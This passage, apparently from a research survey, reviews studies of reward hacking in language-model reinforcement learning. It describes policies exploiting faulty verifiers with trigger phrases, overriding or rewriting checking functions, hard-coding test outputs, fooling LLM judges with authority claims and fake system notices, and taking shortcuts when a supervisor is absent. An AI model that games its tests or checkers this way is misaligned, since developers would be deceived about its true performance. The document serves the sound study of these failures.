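| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |

The phrase "to the result" occurs naturally in worked arithmetic, as in "add 740.756 to the result". The policy used it at every addition and still got many answers right, but because the phrase guaranteed the reward, training gave it no incentive to get the rest right. The phrase "reason step by" came from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt over and over without answering. Once every rollout in a group did this, all earned the same reward, so there was no training signal to restore the arithmetic.

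The rarer phrase with negative conditional advantage, "let me verify", did almost no harm. The policy learned to solve the sums without it, and the phrase became less common. In the two-option model of the previous section, an exploit that the checker always accepts can't become less common in this way. But in a real network, honest solutions share parameters with everything else, so reinforcing correct responses that lack a phrase can make the phrase less likely. In Moya and colleagues' terms, this would be leakage of the opposite sign.

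Gupta and Joshi summarize the result by saying that the damage follows conditional advantage multiplied by starting frequency, but the four examples don't fall in that order. The negative phrase with a product of −0.017 ends in total collapse, the one with −0.008 ends in near-perfect accuracy, and the two positive phrases end up in between. A threshold seems to separate the two negative phrases, but the experiment doesn't locate it. The experiment also covers only phrases that start at a frequency of 5 per cent or more, far above the starting frequency of most natural exploits.

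### A narrower error region that did more harm

The tolerance errors accepted wrong answers on both sides of the right one. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted region and put all of it on one side, so the checker accepted answers that were somewhat too high but none that were too low, or the reverse. Although this checker started with a lower false-positive rate, it led to worse results, especially for OLMo.

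Suppose the right answer is 100, and the policy's answers are scattered a few units around whatever value it aims for. If the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, the policy has no incentive to be exact, but it loses nothing by aiming at 100. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, a policy that aims at 100 loses the reward on about half of its attempts, while one that aims at 105 nearly always receives it, so the policy has an incentive to aim too high. Egashira and colleagues give the same explanation, that one-sided errors push the policy to overestimate or underestimate, though they didn't isolate the effect in a separate test.

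### Occasional access to a perfect checker

A developer may be able to use an accurate checker on some training steps. Egashira and colleagues simulated this by switching between the faulty checker and a perfect one. For errors that caused a plateau, using the perfect checker on one step in ten mostly turned the plateau into a delay. For "python", using it on one step in ten slowed the collapse only slightly, and preventing the collapse required using it on every second step.

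In most cases the policy kept the exploit, learning to include the trigger and also do the arithmetic correctly. Every rollout on the faulty steps then earned the reward, so all the advantages were zero and only the perfect checker still affected what the policy learned. A developer monitoring the faulty checker would see its false-positive rate stay near 100 per cent even as true reward recovered.

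### Wrong answer keys

Errors that depend on the question behave differently from both random flips and keywords. A faulty answer key rewards only one wrong answer to a question, whereas a flipped verdict can reward any of them. The effect of a faulty key depends on how often the policy gives the wrong answer it rewards.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied the worst case, in which the wrong answers in the answer key are the model's own. *Spurious Rewards* had used such a key and reported accuracy within 5 per cent of clean training. When Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of that key's supposedly wrong labels, eight were correct. They rechecked the dataset with stronger language models, a symbolic equivalence checker and manual samples, and removed 16.4 per cent of it. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the remaining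 12,769 problems, all with wrong labels.

The resulting model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct labels. Across five benchmarks, the average drop in score grew from 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the labels were wrong to 9.8 points when all were wrong. When allowed several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong labels scored up to 6.1 points lower than it had before training.

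During training, the policy earned an average reward 149 per cent higher on the wrong labels than on the correct ones, because it was already inclined to give those wrong answers. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which training rewards the model for its existing mistakes and makes it explore alternatives less. The policy thus earns undeserved reward by repeating a different mistake on each question. Gupta and Joshi class such labels among the errors a policy cannot exploit, which is true only in the sense that no single trick works on every question.

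When every label is wrong, the checker rejects all correct answers and J is negative on every question. The model's single-attempt accuracy still rose slightly after training, although the theory for random errors predicts a collapse. Its accuracy was close to, or a little below, that of a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format, which suggests that formatting accounts for most of the gain. The mistakes had little in common, so training on one did little to make another more likely. When Zhu and Kang replaced the labels with random integers, which the policy could seldom match, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, depending on the benchmark.

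Human mistakes can also harm training. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 372. Five models trained on the original labels scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones. A correction method designed for random noise didn't help consistently, even in the mathematics experiment, where Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates. Flawed programming tests may do less harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that the share of wrong programs passing such tests didn't grow during training in any of three model families.

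### Does structure matter more than rate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that an error's structure matters more than its rate. The structure determines whether training slows, stalls or collapses, and the rate determines how much harm that does. The arithmetic experiment supports this. A checker that accepted a random half of wrong answers left OLMo at 87.4 per cent accuracy, whereas one that accepted wrong answers only if they contained "python" left it at 2.0 per cent.

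Random noise can lower a policy's final accuracy as well as slow its training. Developers often add a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for drifting from the starting model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) extended Mroueh's formula for training with this penalty to random errors. It proved that the policy settles at a lower accuracy than it would with an error-free checker, however long training continues. In the earlier example, where clean training settles near 68 per cent, the extended formula gives about 45 per cent if the checker flips 20 per cent of verdicts.

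Gupta and Joshi put the losses in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments at between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Leaving out GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update may have caused part of this. In a short test, restoring the limit recovered about 6 points. But OLMo also finished 13.5 points lower than it did with clean training in the arithmetic task when the checker rejected half of all correct answers at random. The claim that random errors only cause delay holds at best for long training without a KL penalty.

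The evidence for the general claim is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

A follow-up by Egashira and colleagues shows most directly that the rate of an error can change the outcome. They varied how often the checker accepted responses containing "python" and kept the structure of the error the same. At 100 per cent, training collapsed. At 80 per cent, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen's true reward fell, began to recover after about step 100 and levelled off below the clean run. At 50 per cent, the policy stopped using the exploit, and its learning curve was close to the clean one.

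Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50 per cent result to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses the perfect checker's verdicts, so it doesn't depend on how often the faulty checker accepts the trigger. The growth condition explains the result better. Honest attempts succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the start and about 90 per cent after clean training. Their success rate overtakes that of an exploit the checker accepts half the time fairly early, and that of one it accepts 80 per cent of the time much later. It never overtakes that of an exploit the checker always accepts. A checker's average error rate doesn't show this difference, because it combines how often the checker accepts the trigger with how rarely an untrained policy produces it.

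## How a policy comes to try an exploit at all

Some exploits are so rare in the untrained model that they may never appear during a training run. In a run of 76,800 responses, the size that Lyu and colleagues used, an exploit with a starting propensity of 1 in 100,000 has a 54 per cent chance of appearing at least once, and one with a propensity of 1 in a million has a 7 per cent chance. These figures assume a constant propensity, but training on other responses can raise or lower it.

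### Text, hints, tools and chance

Text can change a model's propensity to try exploits even if it contains no example of one. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on documents that discussed the tendency of Anthropic's model Claude to hack rewards but never demonstrated it. They found that this could increase or decrease reward hacking, but describe the results as preliminary. Anthropic researchers also used synthetic documents in a study that trained models on the company's production coding environments, according to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*.

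Researchers can also use the prompt to tell the model about a flaw it could exploit. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a correct program would fail them. The system prompt, the instructions that come before the task, hinted at the available exploits. This design makes exploits very likely, which suits a study of their after-effects, but it doesn't estimate how often a policy would find them unaided.

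Some exploits also require access. A policy can't alter a test file without write permission, and an agent that can run commands and edit files has more ways to interfere with its own evaluation than a model that only returns text. But access alone doesn't determine how often a model exploits a task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two sibling models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical multi-step tasks with tools. R1-Zero, which was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, exploited the tasks substantially more often. The two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison shows only an association, but it suggests that a model can carry a tendency to exploit from one round of reinforcement learning into the next.

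The remaining source is chance during sampling, which depends partly on how many rollouts the developer draws. Deng and colleagues used between 16 and 64 rollouts per prompt and found that larger numbers could make exploits dominant earlier. They attribute this to a better chance of finding a rare exploit. If each rollout has a 1 per cent chance of containing an exploit, a group of 16 contains at least one 15 per cent of the time, and a group of 64 does so 47 per cent of the time. GRPO's formula also gives a rare success a larger advantage in a larger group. When every other attempt fails, a lone success gets an advantage of 2.47 in a group of 8 but 7.88 in a group of 64. Averaging the update over more rollouts offsets part of this, but the expected push towards a rare exploit still grows with the square root of the group size.

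A policy may also start using an exploit on one prompt because training rewarded it on another. Deng and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their training runs and used it to rank prompts by how strongly a rewarded exploit on each one raised the rate of exploits elsewhere. In one of their environments, the prompt showed a few example tests, and passing those was enough for full reward. At first, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass were fairly common, and programs that simply listed the expected outputs were much rarer. The programs that listed outputs came to dominate, presumably because that method works on any prompt with visible examples.

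### Countdown-Code and the effect of a few bad examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on fine-tuning data, using a task where both measured and true reward can be calculated exactly with little compute. The model gets a handful of numbers and must combine them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make a target, using each number once. The problem comes as two short program files, one with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other with the function that checks the answer.

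The model has to return both files. It can fill in a valid expression, which is the intended solution. It can also change the numbers or the target to fit an expression it has already found, or change the checking function to accept anything. Since every response must include the checker, tampering takes no extra step, which probably makes the exploit easier to find by chance than in a system that keeps its tests elsewhere.

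The measured reward was 1 if the returned test passed and 0 otherwise. The true reward was 1 only if the expression solved the original problem. The researchers trained with the measured reward plus a small reward for correct formatting, and kept the true reward for evaluation. They counted a response as an exploit when its measured reward was 1 and its true reward was 0.

Eight Llama and Qwen models, with three to eight billion parameters, were first trained directly with GRPO. All eight had the same opportunity to cheat, but only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the checker. The other six got better at the arithmetic.

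The researchers then added distillation, a common preparatory step in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked answers. They collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, which had sometimes tampered with the checker when it couldn't find a solution. Following usual practice, they kept all 15,599 answers that passed the test. This filter removes honest failures but keeps successful exploits, which made up about 1.2 per cent of the final set, or fewer than 200 examples.

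After fine-tuning on this set, the six models that had resisted still exploited the checker at a rate close to zero. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate in some of them. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, exploits peaked at 80 to 90 per cent of responses during training and exceeded 96 per cent in the final evaluation, while the true reward fell. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 per cent, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

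To check that the bad examples were responsible, the researchers removed them and repeated the procedure with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Exploits stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and true reward reached about 0.78, higher than with any other remedy they tried.

The examples also appear to have influenced which exploit the policy learned. The fine-tuned 7B model almost always overrode the checking function, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to exploit without any examples, always changed the target instead. The two models differ in size as well as preparation, so this comparison is less conclusive than the removal test.

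In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues varied the proportion of exploits in a fine-tuning set of 2,000 examples. The figures below are approximate exploit rates after reinforcement learning.

| Model | 5% exploits in the data | 10% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

In all three models, exploits took off latest with 5 per cent contamination. The researchers conclude that the proportion of bad examples matters, whereas earlier work on data poisoning found that a roughly fixed number was enough regardless of dataset size. The sweep alone can't separate the two explanations, because every dataset had 2,000 examples and so the number of exploits rose with the proportion, from 100 to 200 to 400. A comparison with the earlier experiment is more informative. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20 per cent after fine-tuning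 on nearly 190 exploits among 15,599 examples, but reached about 80 per cent after only 100 exploits among 2,000. This supports the view that proportion matters more than number, although the larger dataset also gave the model far more honest examples.

Honest examples may even reduce a model's existing tendency to exploit. Qwen2.5-3B exploited the checker about 60 per cent of the time when it went straight into reinforcement learning, but only 19 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on data that was 95 per cent honest.

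The researchers also tested whether the behaviour carried over to other programming tasks. They took three models trained on the number puzzles and gave them problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. A second language model judged whether each program that passed the visible tests had exploited them, for example by copying the expected outputs. Its agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial.

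Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share of exploits rose from 4 per cent in the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 41 per cent after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and from 3 to 38 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In Qwen3-8B it was 3 per cent after fine-tuning and 17 per cent after reinforcement learning. On harder problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, the final rates were 10 to 14 per cent. The models had learned to override a checker, but in the new tasks they mostly hard-coded answers. A tendency to aim at passing the tests therefore seems to have transferred along with, or instead of, the specific trick. The new tasks used a similar prompt and the same two-file format, which may have helped the transfer.

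### EleutherAI's failed attempts

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a mostly unsuccessful attempt to produce exploits by reinforcement learning. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own flawed checker, with a secure checker for comparison. Some exploits were trivial, such as adding a particular comment, and others were hard for the best open coding models of the time. Every problem description contained a clue, disguised as a specification, log or error message, from which a model could in principle work out the flaw.

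The group worked mainly with Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. It tried single attempts, repeated attempts with feedback, different mixtures of exploits and different training settings. The models were very slow to learn to exploit the flaws, if they learned at all, unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits. In one plotted run, the gap between the flawed checkers' rewards and the secure checker's grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Many cases in that gap were real attempts at the task that had bugs but passed inadequate tests.

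To find out why, the group fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of the exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35 per cent of them. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25 per cent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 per cent. The group tentatively suggests that Qwen3's propensity to exploit doesn't generalise readily from one problem to another, so rewarding an exploit on one problem does little to make exploits more common on others.

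*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that the UK AI Security Institute later used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS and Olmo-3, another open model family, to reward hack consistently. This fits EleutherAI's explanation. But the institute was reproducing the Anthropic study, in which the models learned about the exploits from hints or synthetic documents, so the choice of model may not explain the difference.

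Qwen3 models have also exploited flaws readily elsewhere. In Countdown-Code, Qwen3-8B learned to cheat almost completely with contaminated examples, but did not learn to cheat without them. In Wu and Tang (2026), *From Rebound to Remedy*, the same model rewrote its tests in 75 per cent of cases after training with permission to do so. A single exploit works on every problem in both of those environments, whereas each type of exploit in EleutherAI's applies to about 29 problems on average. If the policy doesn't generalise between types, it has to discover and reinforce 26 rare exploits separately, which would slow learning even in a model that quickly adopts a universal exploit.

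### Early failure and the rebound

A model's first attempts at an exploit may fail even if the exploit can work on every problem. Wu and Tang trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. They chose models that predate the routine use of reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, so that any exploits would come from training in the experiment. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests. The models could rewrite the function that ran the tests, but no prompt asked them to.

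Training went through three phases, with the same pattern in five separate runs of each model.

- In roughly the first 10 steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests, but most of the new tests still contained real checks, and the model's own program failed them.
- From about step 10 to step 25, the policy mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- After about step 25, it went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with statements that could not fail. This version soon dominated.

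The starting propensity for tampering was therefore high, but the acceptance rate was so low that exposure was small. Under the growth condition, the early version had to decline because it earned even less than honest attempts did. Wu and Tang suggest that honest attempts in the middle phase improved the model's grasp of what a passing output looks like, and that this led to the better exploit. A simpler explanation, also consistent with the three phases, is that the working version was already present at a very low rate and took about 25 steps to grow.

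The rebound depended on how much honest reward was available. Without access to the tests, the trained Phi model solved 15.2 per cent of the LeetCode test problems and Llama 6.8 per cent. When Wu and Tang switched to easy and medium problems, Phi kept solving them honestly and never rebounded, but Llama still solved fewer than Phi and did rebound. They then limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10 out of 256. In both models, tighter limits shortened the honest phase and made the rebound start earlier. Because the limit left the problems and the exploit unchanged, it isolates the effect of the supply of honest reward better than the change in difficulty does.

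Wu and Tang present this as a stress test rather than a typical system, and note that denying an agent write access to its tests is generally simpler than the training method they propose. The middle phase makes monitoring difficult, because an observer who stopped watching at step 20 would have seen tampering appear and fade, but missed it taking over shortly afterwards.

### When more exploration did not help

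If chance determines which strategies a policy finds, more varied sampling might help it find the intended solution before an exploit becomes dominant. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of four AI Safety Gridworlds, small grid puzzles from 2017. Each puzzle has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden one, which measures what the designer wanted. Before training, all the models scored near the bottom with no comparable gap between the two rewards, so the later gap came from training.

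In a puzzle called Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track and is rewarded for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained policies instead stepped back and forth over a single arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, they reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, compared with roughly 50 for completing laps. In Absent Supervisor, a short route crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The policies took this route when the supervisor was absent, which counts as a failure under the hidden reward.

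Çağatan and Zhao tried several ways of making the policies explore.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompt urging the model to try unexplored areas (Absent Supervisor) | More exploration at first, then the same shortcut |
| Memory of 10 past steps instead of 2 (Absent Supervisor) | Same shortcut |
| Comparing individual steps as well as whole attempts (Absent Supervisor, Island Navigation) | Same failures |
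| Small bonus for varied output | No change to the exploits |
| Bonus ten times larger | Incoherent output and unstable training |

The paper concludes that the models are competent enough to find a nearby reward immediately and settle on it before sampling a better strategy. That fits Island Navigation, where smaller models walked into water because ending the attempt early incurred fewer step penalties than a longer failure. Reaching the goal would have earned far more, but most of the policies never learned to.

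This explanation fits the other two puzzles less well. In the same paper, a much larger Qwen model completed laps of Boat Race without any training and earned an observed reward of 24, barely more than the 22 the trained policies got from their exploit. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more than the safe route whenever the supervisor is away. Even if exploration had turned up the intended behaviour, training would have favoured it weakly or not at all. Exploration can help when the intended solution earns clearly more reward but is hard to find. When it doesn't earn more, exploring widely mainly gives the policy more chances to discover exploits.

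### Does training amplify exploits or compose new ones?

In the cases so far, the starting model needed to have some chance of trying the exploit. Researchers disagree about whether training can also create strategies that the starting model would practically never produce, and nearly all the evidence concerns honest reasoning rather than exploits.

Researchers usually test whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Qu (2026) summarizes the main results in *Primitives and Paths*. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that trained models do much better than their base models on a single attempt, but that the base models often catch up when given enough attempts. Zhao and colleagues found that year that training concentrates on patterns the model acquired in pretraining. Both results suggest that reinforcement learning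 makes existing solutions more common without adding new ones.

By contrast, Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions separately, withholding the combination, and the models then learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that the advantage from reinforcement learning depended on what the model had learned beforehand. When the model had learned the component skills, the version trained with reinforcement learning kept its lead at up to 512 attempts. When the model had memorized the combined task during fine-tuning, the version without reinforcement learning caught up by 32 attempts.

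*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on solvable sub-tasks can build long chains of reasoning that were absent from the base model. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. If a solution needs ten independent steps and the model gets each right 60 per cent of the time, it completes the chain in 0.6 per cent of attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds in 60 per cent. On this account, whether a solution is new or just very rare depends partly on how many samples anyone draws. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) adds the theoretical condition that training learns a combination efficiently when correct intermediate steps give a clear advantage. Without that advantage, training may settle on an inferior combination, and in some cases the quality of the base model determines which happens.

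Qu's own experiment shows how much the starting point matters. Each problem chained two to four operations on a five-digit string, and each operation either rotated the digits or added three to the first digit. Three small models received different preparation before identical training with GRPO. The table gives their single-attempt success on new problems before and after GRPO.

| Preparation | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
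|---|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| Both operations, never combined | 0 → 0% | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2% | 54.8 → 97.9% | 4.6 → 31.1% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8% | 96.0 → 98.9% | 19.2 → 86.8% |

All three models could perform each operation almost perfectly on its own, yet two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning until they had seen some examples combining the two. Gemma appeared to be an exception. It had failed every test problem in 64 attempts each, but it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for it to start learning.

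Exploits often combine ordinary skills. Tampering with a test suite, for example, requires finding the tests, understanding what they check, and editing a file. If training only amplifies behaviours the starting model already produces, a developer could sample that model many times and find most of the exploits that the coming run might reinforce. A stronger model would be riskier mainly because its samples would already contain more working exploits. If training also combines existing skills into new behaviours, sampling would miss some exploits. A stronger model would have more skills to combine, and rewarding intended solutions could bring a complex exploit within reach by making each step more reliable, even though the checker had never rewarded the exploit itself.

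There is little direct evidence about which of these happens with exploits. EleutherAI found that fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, which favours amplification. For at least one type of exploit, however, the models succeeded only after fine-tuning. In Qu's experiment, some models failed the second operation on its own but used it correctly inside longer solutions, so testing component skills separately may miss some that a policy can use in context.

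Checking the starting model thoroughly is also difficult. In a follow-up post, EleutherAI considered estimating very small exploit rates by importance sampling, which draws samples from a model that exploits more often and then corrects for the difference. If the true rate were so low that a whole training run would probably produce no exploits, a developer could treat the run as fairly safe. But the same exploit can be written in a great many ways, and the model used for sampling may miss most of them.

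## Predicting which exploit is found first

No audit finds every exploit in advance, but before training starts, a developer can measure how often the starting policy produces each known exploit and how often the checker accepts it. Lyu and colleagues tested whether the product of these two rates, called the exposure, predicts which exploit a policy will take up first.

### A worked example

They express exposure as a number of rewards per training step. With N rollouts per step, an exploit that the policy produces at rate p and the judge accepts at rate a earns, at the start of training, an average of

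exposure = N × p × a

rewards per step. In their runs N was 256. One of their starting policies claimed in 2.13 per cent of its responses that an advanced method had confirmed the answer, and the judge accepted this authority claim 61 per cent of the time. Its exposure was therefore 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3. The same judge accepted another exploit, the promise of a proof that never follows, 90 per cent of the time. But the policy produced this missing proof in only 0.59 per cent of responses, which gives an exposure of about 1.4.

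In training, the authority claim spread first, with its onset at step 60, although a developer who had tested only the judge would have predicted the missing proof. Lyu and colleagues reason that an exploit takes off once the policy has been rewarded for it a roughly fixed number of times, so the exploit that accumulates rewards fastest at the start should take off first.

### Fourteen exploits at three doses

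Lyu and colleagues planted these exploits in their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, because it almost never produced them unprompted. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers to mathematics problems, replaced some with examples from 14 families of exploit, and fine-tuned the policy on the resulting set. Thirteen of the families come from *From Accuracy to Robustness* by Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) and range from random characters to verdicts addressed to the grader. The fourteenth consists of stock opening phrases with no reasoning after them and comes from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025).

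Lyu and colleagues prepared three starting policies, in which each family made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the examples. They rotated these doses so that every family received each dose once. This design, called a Latin square, separates the two factors in exposure. A given judge accepts an exploit equally often whichever policy it grades, but how likely the policy is to produce the exploit changes with the dose.

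The only reward came from a judge, which was one of seven language models with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters. One set of problems contained hard ones, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and the other contained easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. The researchers measured acceptance rates on 471 problems and propensities on 4,000 responses per policy and problem set, and they recorded the exposure scores before training.

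The study had 36 main runs. Of these, 24 paired each of four judges with all three policies on both problem sets. Another nine tested whether the results held for three other judges, using only hard problems. The last three were controls with no planted exploits.

### How well exposure predicted the first exploit

At least one exploit took off in 12 of the 21 runs that combined planted exploits with hard problems. In all 12, the first exploit to take off had the highest exposure, the product of its acceptance rate and propensity. It had the highest acceptance rate in only six of these runs and the highest propensity in two. In five, it ranked first on neither.

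The table also gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen exploit that took off has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Score | First exploit identified (12 runs) | AUROC, first four judges | AUROC, three further judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Acceptance rate alone | 6 | 0.937 | 0.979 |
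| Propensity alone | 2 | 0.847 | – |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 | – |
| Expected-advantage score | 12 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

Acceptance rate alone has almost as high an AUROC as exposure, but many of the comparisons are easy. A quarter of the cases behind the first AUROC column involve xVerify, a judge that accepted no exploit on more than 0.4 per cent of problems, and any score based on acceptance gets those right. Picking the first exploit to spread against a vulnerable judge is harder, and exposure did so correctly 12 times, compared with 6 for acceptance rate.

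The judge's ordinary accuracy was a worse predictor than guessing. This is relevant to the earlier puzzle from Huang and colleagues, whose policy exploited a fine-tuned judge but not the less accurate original. They used a seven-billion-parameter policy and planted no exploits. The policy's average score across six mathematics benchmarks peaked at 55.6 with the fine-tuned judge, compared with 57.3 with the original.

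Lyu and colleagues trained the same three starting policies against both the original judge and a fine-tuned version of it. Fine-tuning raised the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers from 93.3 to 97.9 per cent, but also made it more likely to accept responses that contain no answer. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone symbol on 63 per cent of problems and a stock opening phrase on 61 per cent, compared with 13 and 37 per cent for the original. All three policies exploited the fine-tuned judge, while only one exploited the original.

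No exploit in the main runs took off from an exposure below 1.92. On hard problems, at least one exploit took off in 12 of the 13 runs where the highest exposure reached that level, and in none of the eight where it didn't. The threshold comes from runs with the first four judges, and it correctly predicted whether any exploit would take off in eight of the nine runs with the other three.

Exposure also predicted timing. Across the 12 first onsets, the onset step was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, with an exponent of −1.03. The fitted line predicts onset at about step 138 for an exposure of 2 and step 54 for an exposure of 5. A timing estimate based on replicator dynamics fitted the onsets less well. It assumes a fixed number of rewards, but the number varied between 234 and 804. The 90 per cent prediction windows run from about half the predicted step to nearly twice it.

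As expected, exploits planted at higher doses took off more often. Among the first four judges, no exploit planted at 0.3 per cent took off, compared with two of 112 at 1.2 per cent and seven of 112 at 4.0 per cent. The trend narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), partly because all nine cases came from four families.

### Easy problems and the expected-advantage score

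No exploit took off in any run on easy problems. In each of twelve pairs of runs, the two runs differed only in whether the problems were easy or hard. An exploit took off on the hard problems in seven of these pairs.

Exploits on easy problems also earned rewards. Some had exposures of up to 9.4, far above 1.92, and judges accepted 14.7 per cent of exploit responses on both problem sets. The difference came from the other responses in each group, because GRPO compares each response's reward with the group's average. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23 per cent of all responses to hard problems and 61 to 67 per cent of those to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore received about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one.

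Exposure counts only accepted exploits, but rejected ones also affect training, because their negative advantages push the policy away from the exploit. The expected-advantage score includes both:

p(a − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

Here q₀ is the share of the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts. The bracketed term in the numerator is essentially the gap in the growth condition, and the score is proportional to the exploit's initial growth rate under the policy-gradient law.

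The authority claim, with p = 0.0213 and a = 0.61, has a score of +0.021 on hard problems with q₀ = 0.21. If p and a stayed the same on easy problems with q₀ = 0.64, its exposure would still be 3.3, but its score would be −0.001. The judge would then accept the exploit slightly less often than an average response, so training would make it less common.

The new score's higher AUROC comes mostly from giving such exploits lower scores on easy problems. On hard problems alone, its AUROC is only slightly higher (0.988 against 0.984), and both scores identify all 12 first exploits. Lyu and colleagues treat this comparison as a secondary analysis, outside their five main tests. They also note that the two problem sets differ in source as well as difficulty, although the gap in acceptance was just as clear among problems from a single source.

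### Blocking an exploit, and planting only two

Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one exploit, to imitate a developer patching a known flaw. They again recorded their predictions beforehand. In two runs they blocked the exploit with the highest acceptance rate, and the exploit that had originally spread first still did. In the other two they blocked the exploit that had originally spread first. A different exploit then spread first, and the first onset came only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

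Exposure predicted the right exploit in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the exploit with the highest exposure was a fake system notice, which the judge accepted only slightly more often than an average response, and it did not become more common. The authority claim, third by exposure, spread instead. The expected-advantage score ranked the fake notice lower but was also wrong, because it ranked the missing proof first. The missing proof and the authority claim had nearly equal exposures, at 2.15 and 2.04. Acceptance rate alone was wrong in all four runs, partly because Lyu and colleagues had picked runs where it disagreed with exposure.

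They then planted only two exploits at a time, in 3 to 3.8 per cent of the fine-tuning examples. In each pair, the policy produced one exploit more often and the judge accepted the other more often. The table lists the exploit with the higher exposure first in each pair.

| Planted pair | Exposures | Predicted onset (90% window) | First exploit's onset | Second exploit's onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
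| Authority claim, missing proof | 3.33, 1.35 | 82 (44–153) | 60 | none |
| Same pair, second run | 3.37, 0.89 | 81 (43–151) | 50 | 70 |
| Lone symbol, stock opener | 4.33, 1.46 | 62 (33–117) | 40 | 50 |
| Same pair, second run | 4.55, 1.24 | 59 (32–111) | 40 | 170 |
| Missing proof, fake system notice | 3.23, 1.43 | 84 (45–158) | 60 | none |
| Same pair, second run | 3.66, 1.55 | 74 (40–139) | 50 | none |

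In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which exploit would be found first and the window in which it would appear. Predictions from acceptance rate alone would have been wrong in the first four runs, and predictions from propensity alone would have been wrong in the last two. Every onset came earlier than the central prediction, possibly because each exploit competed with fewer alternatives than in the main runs.

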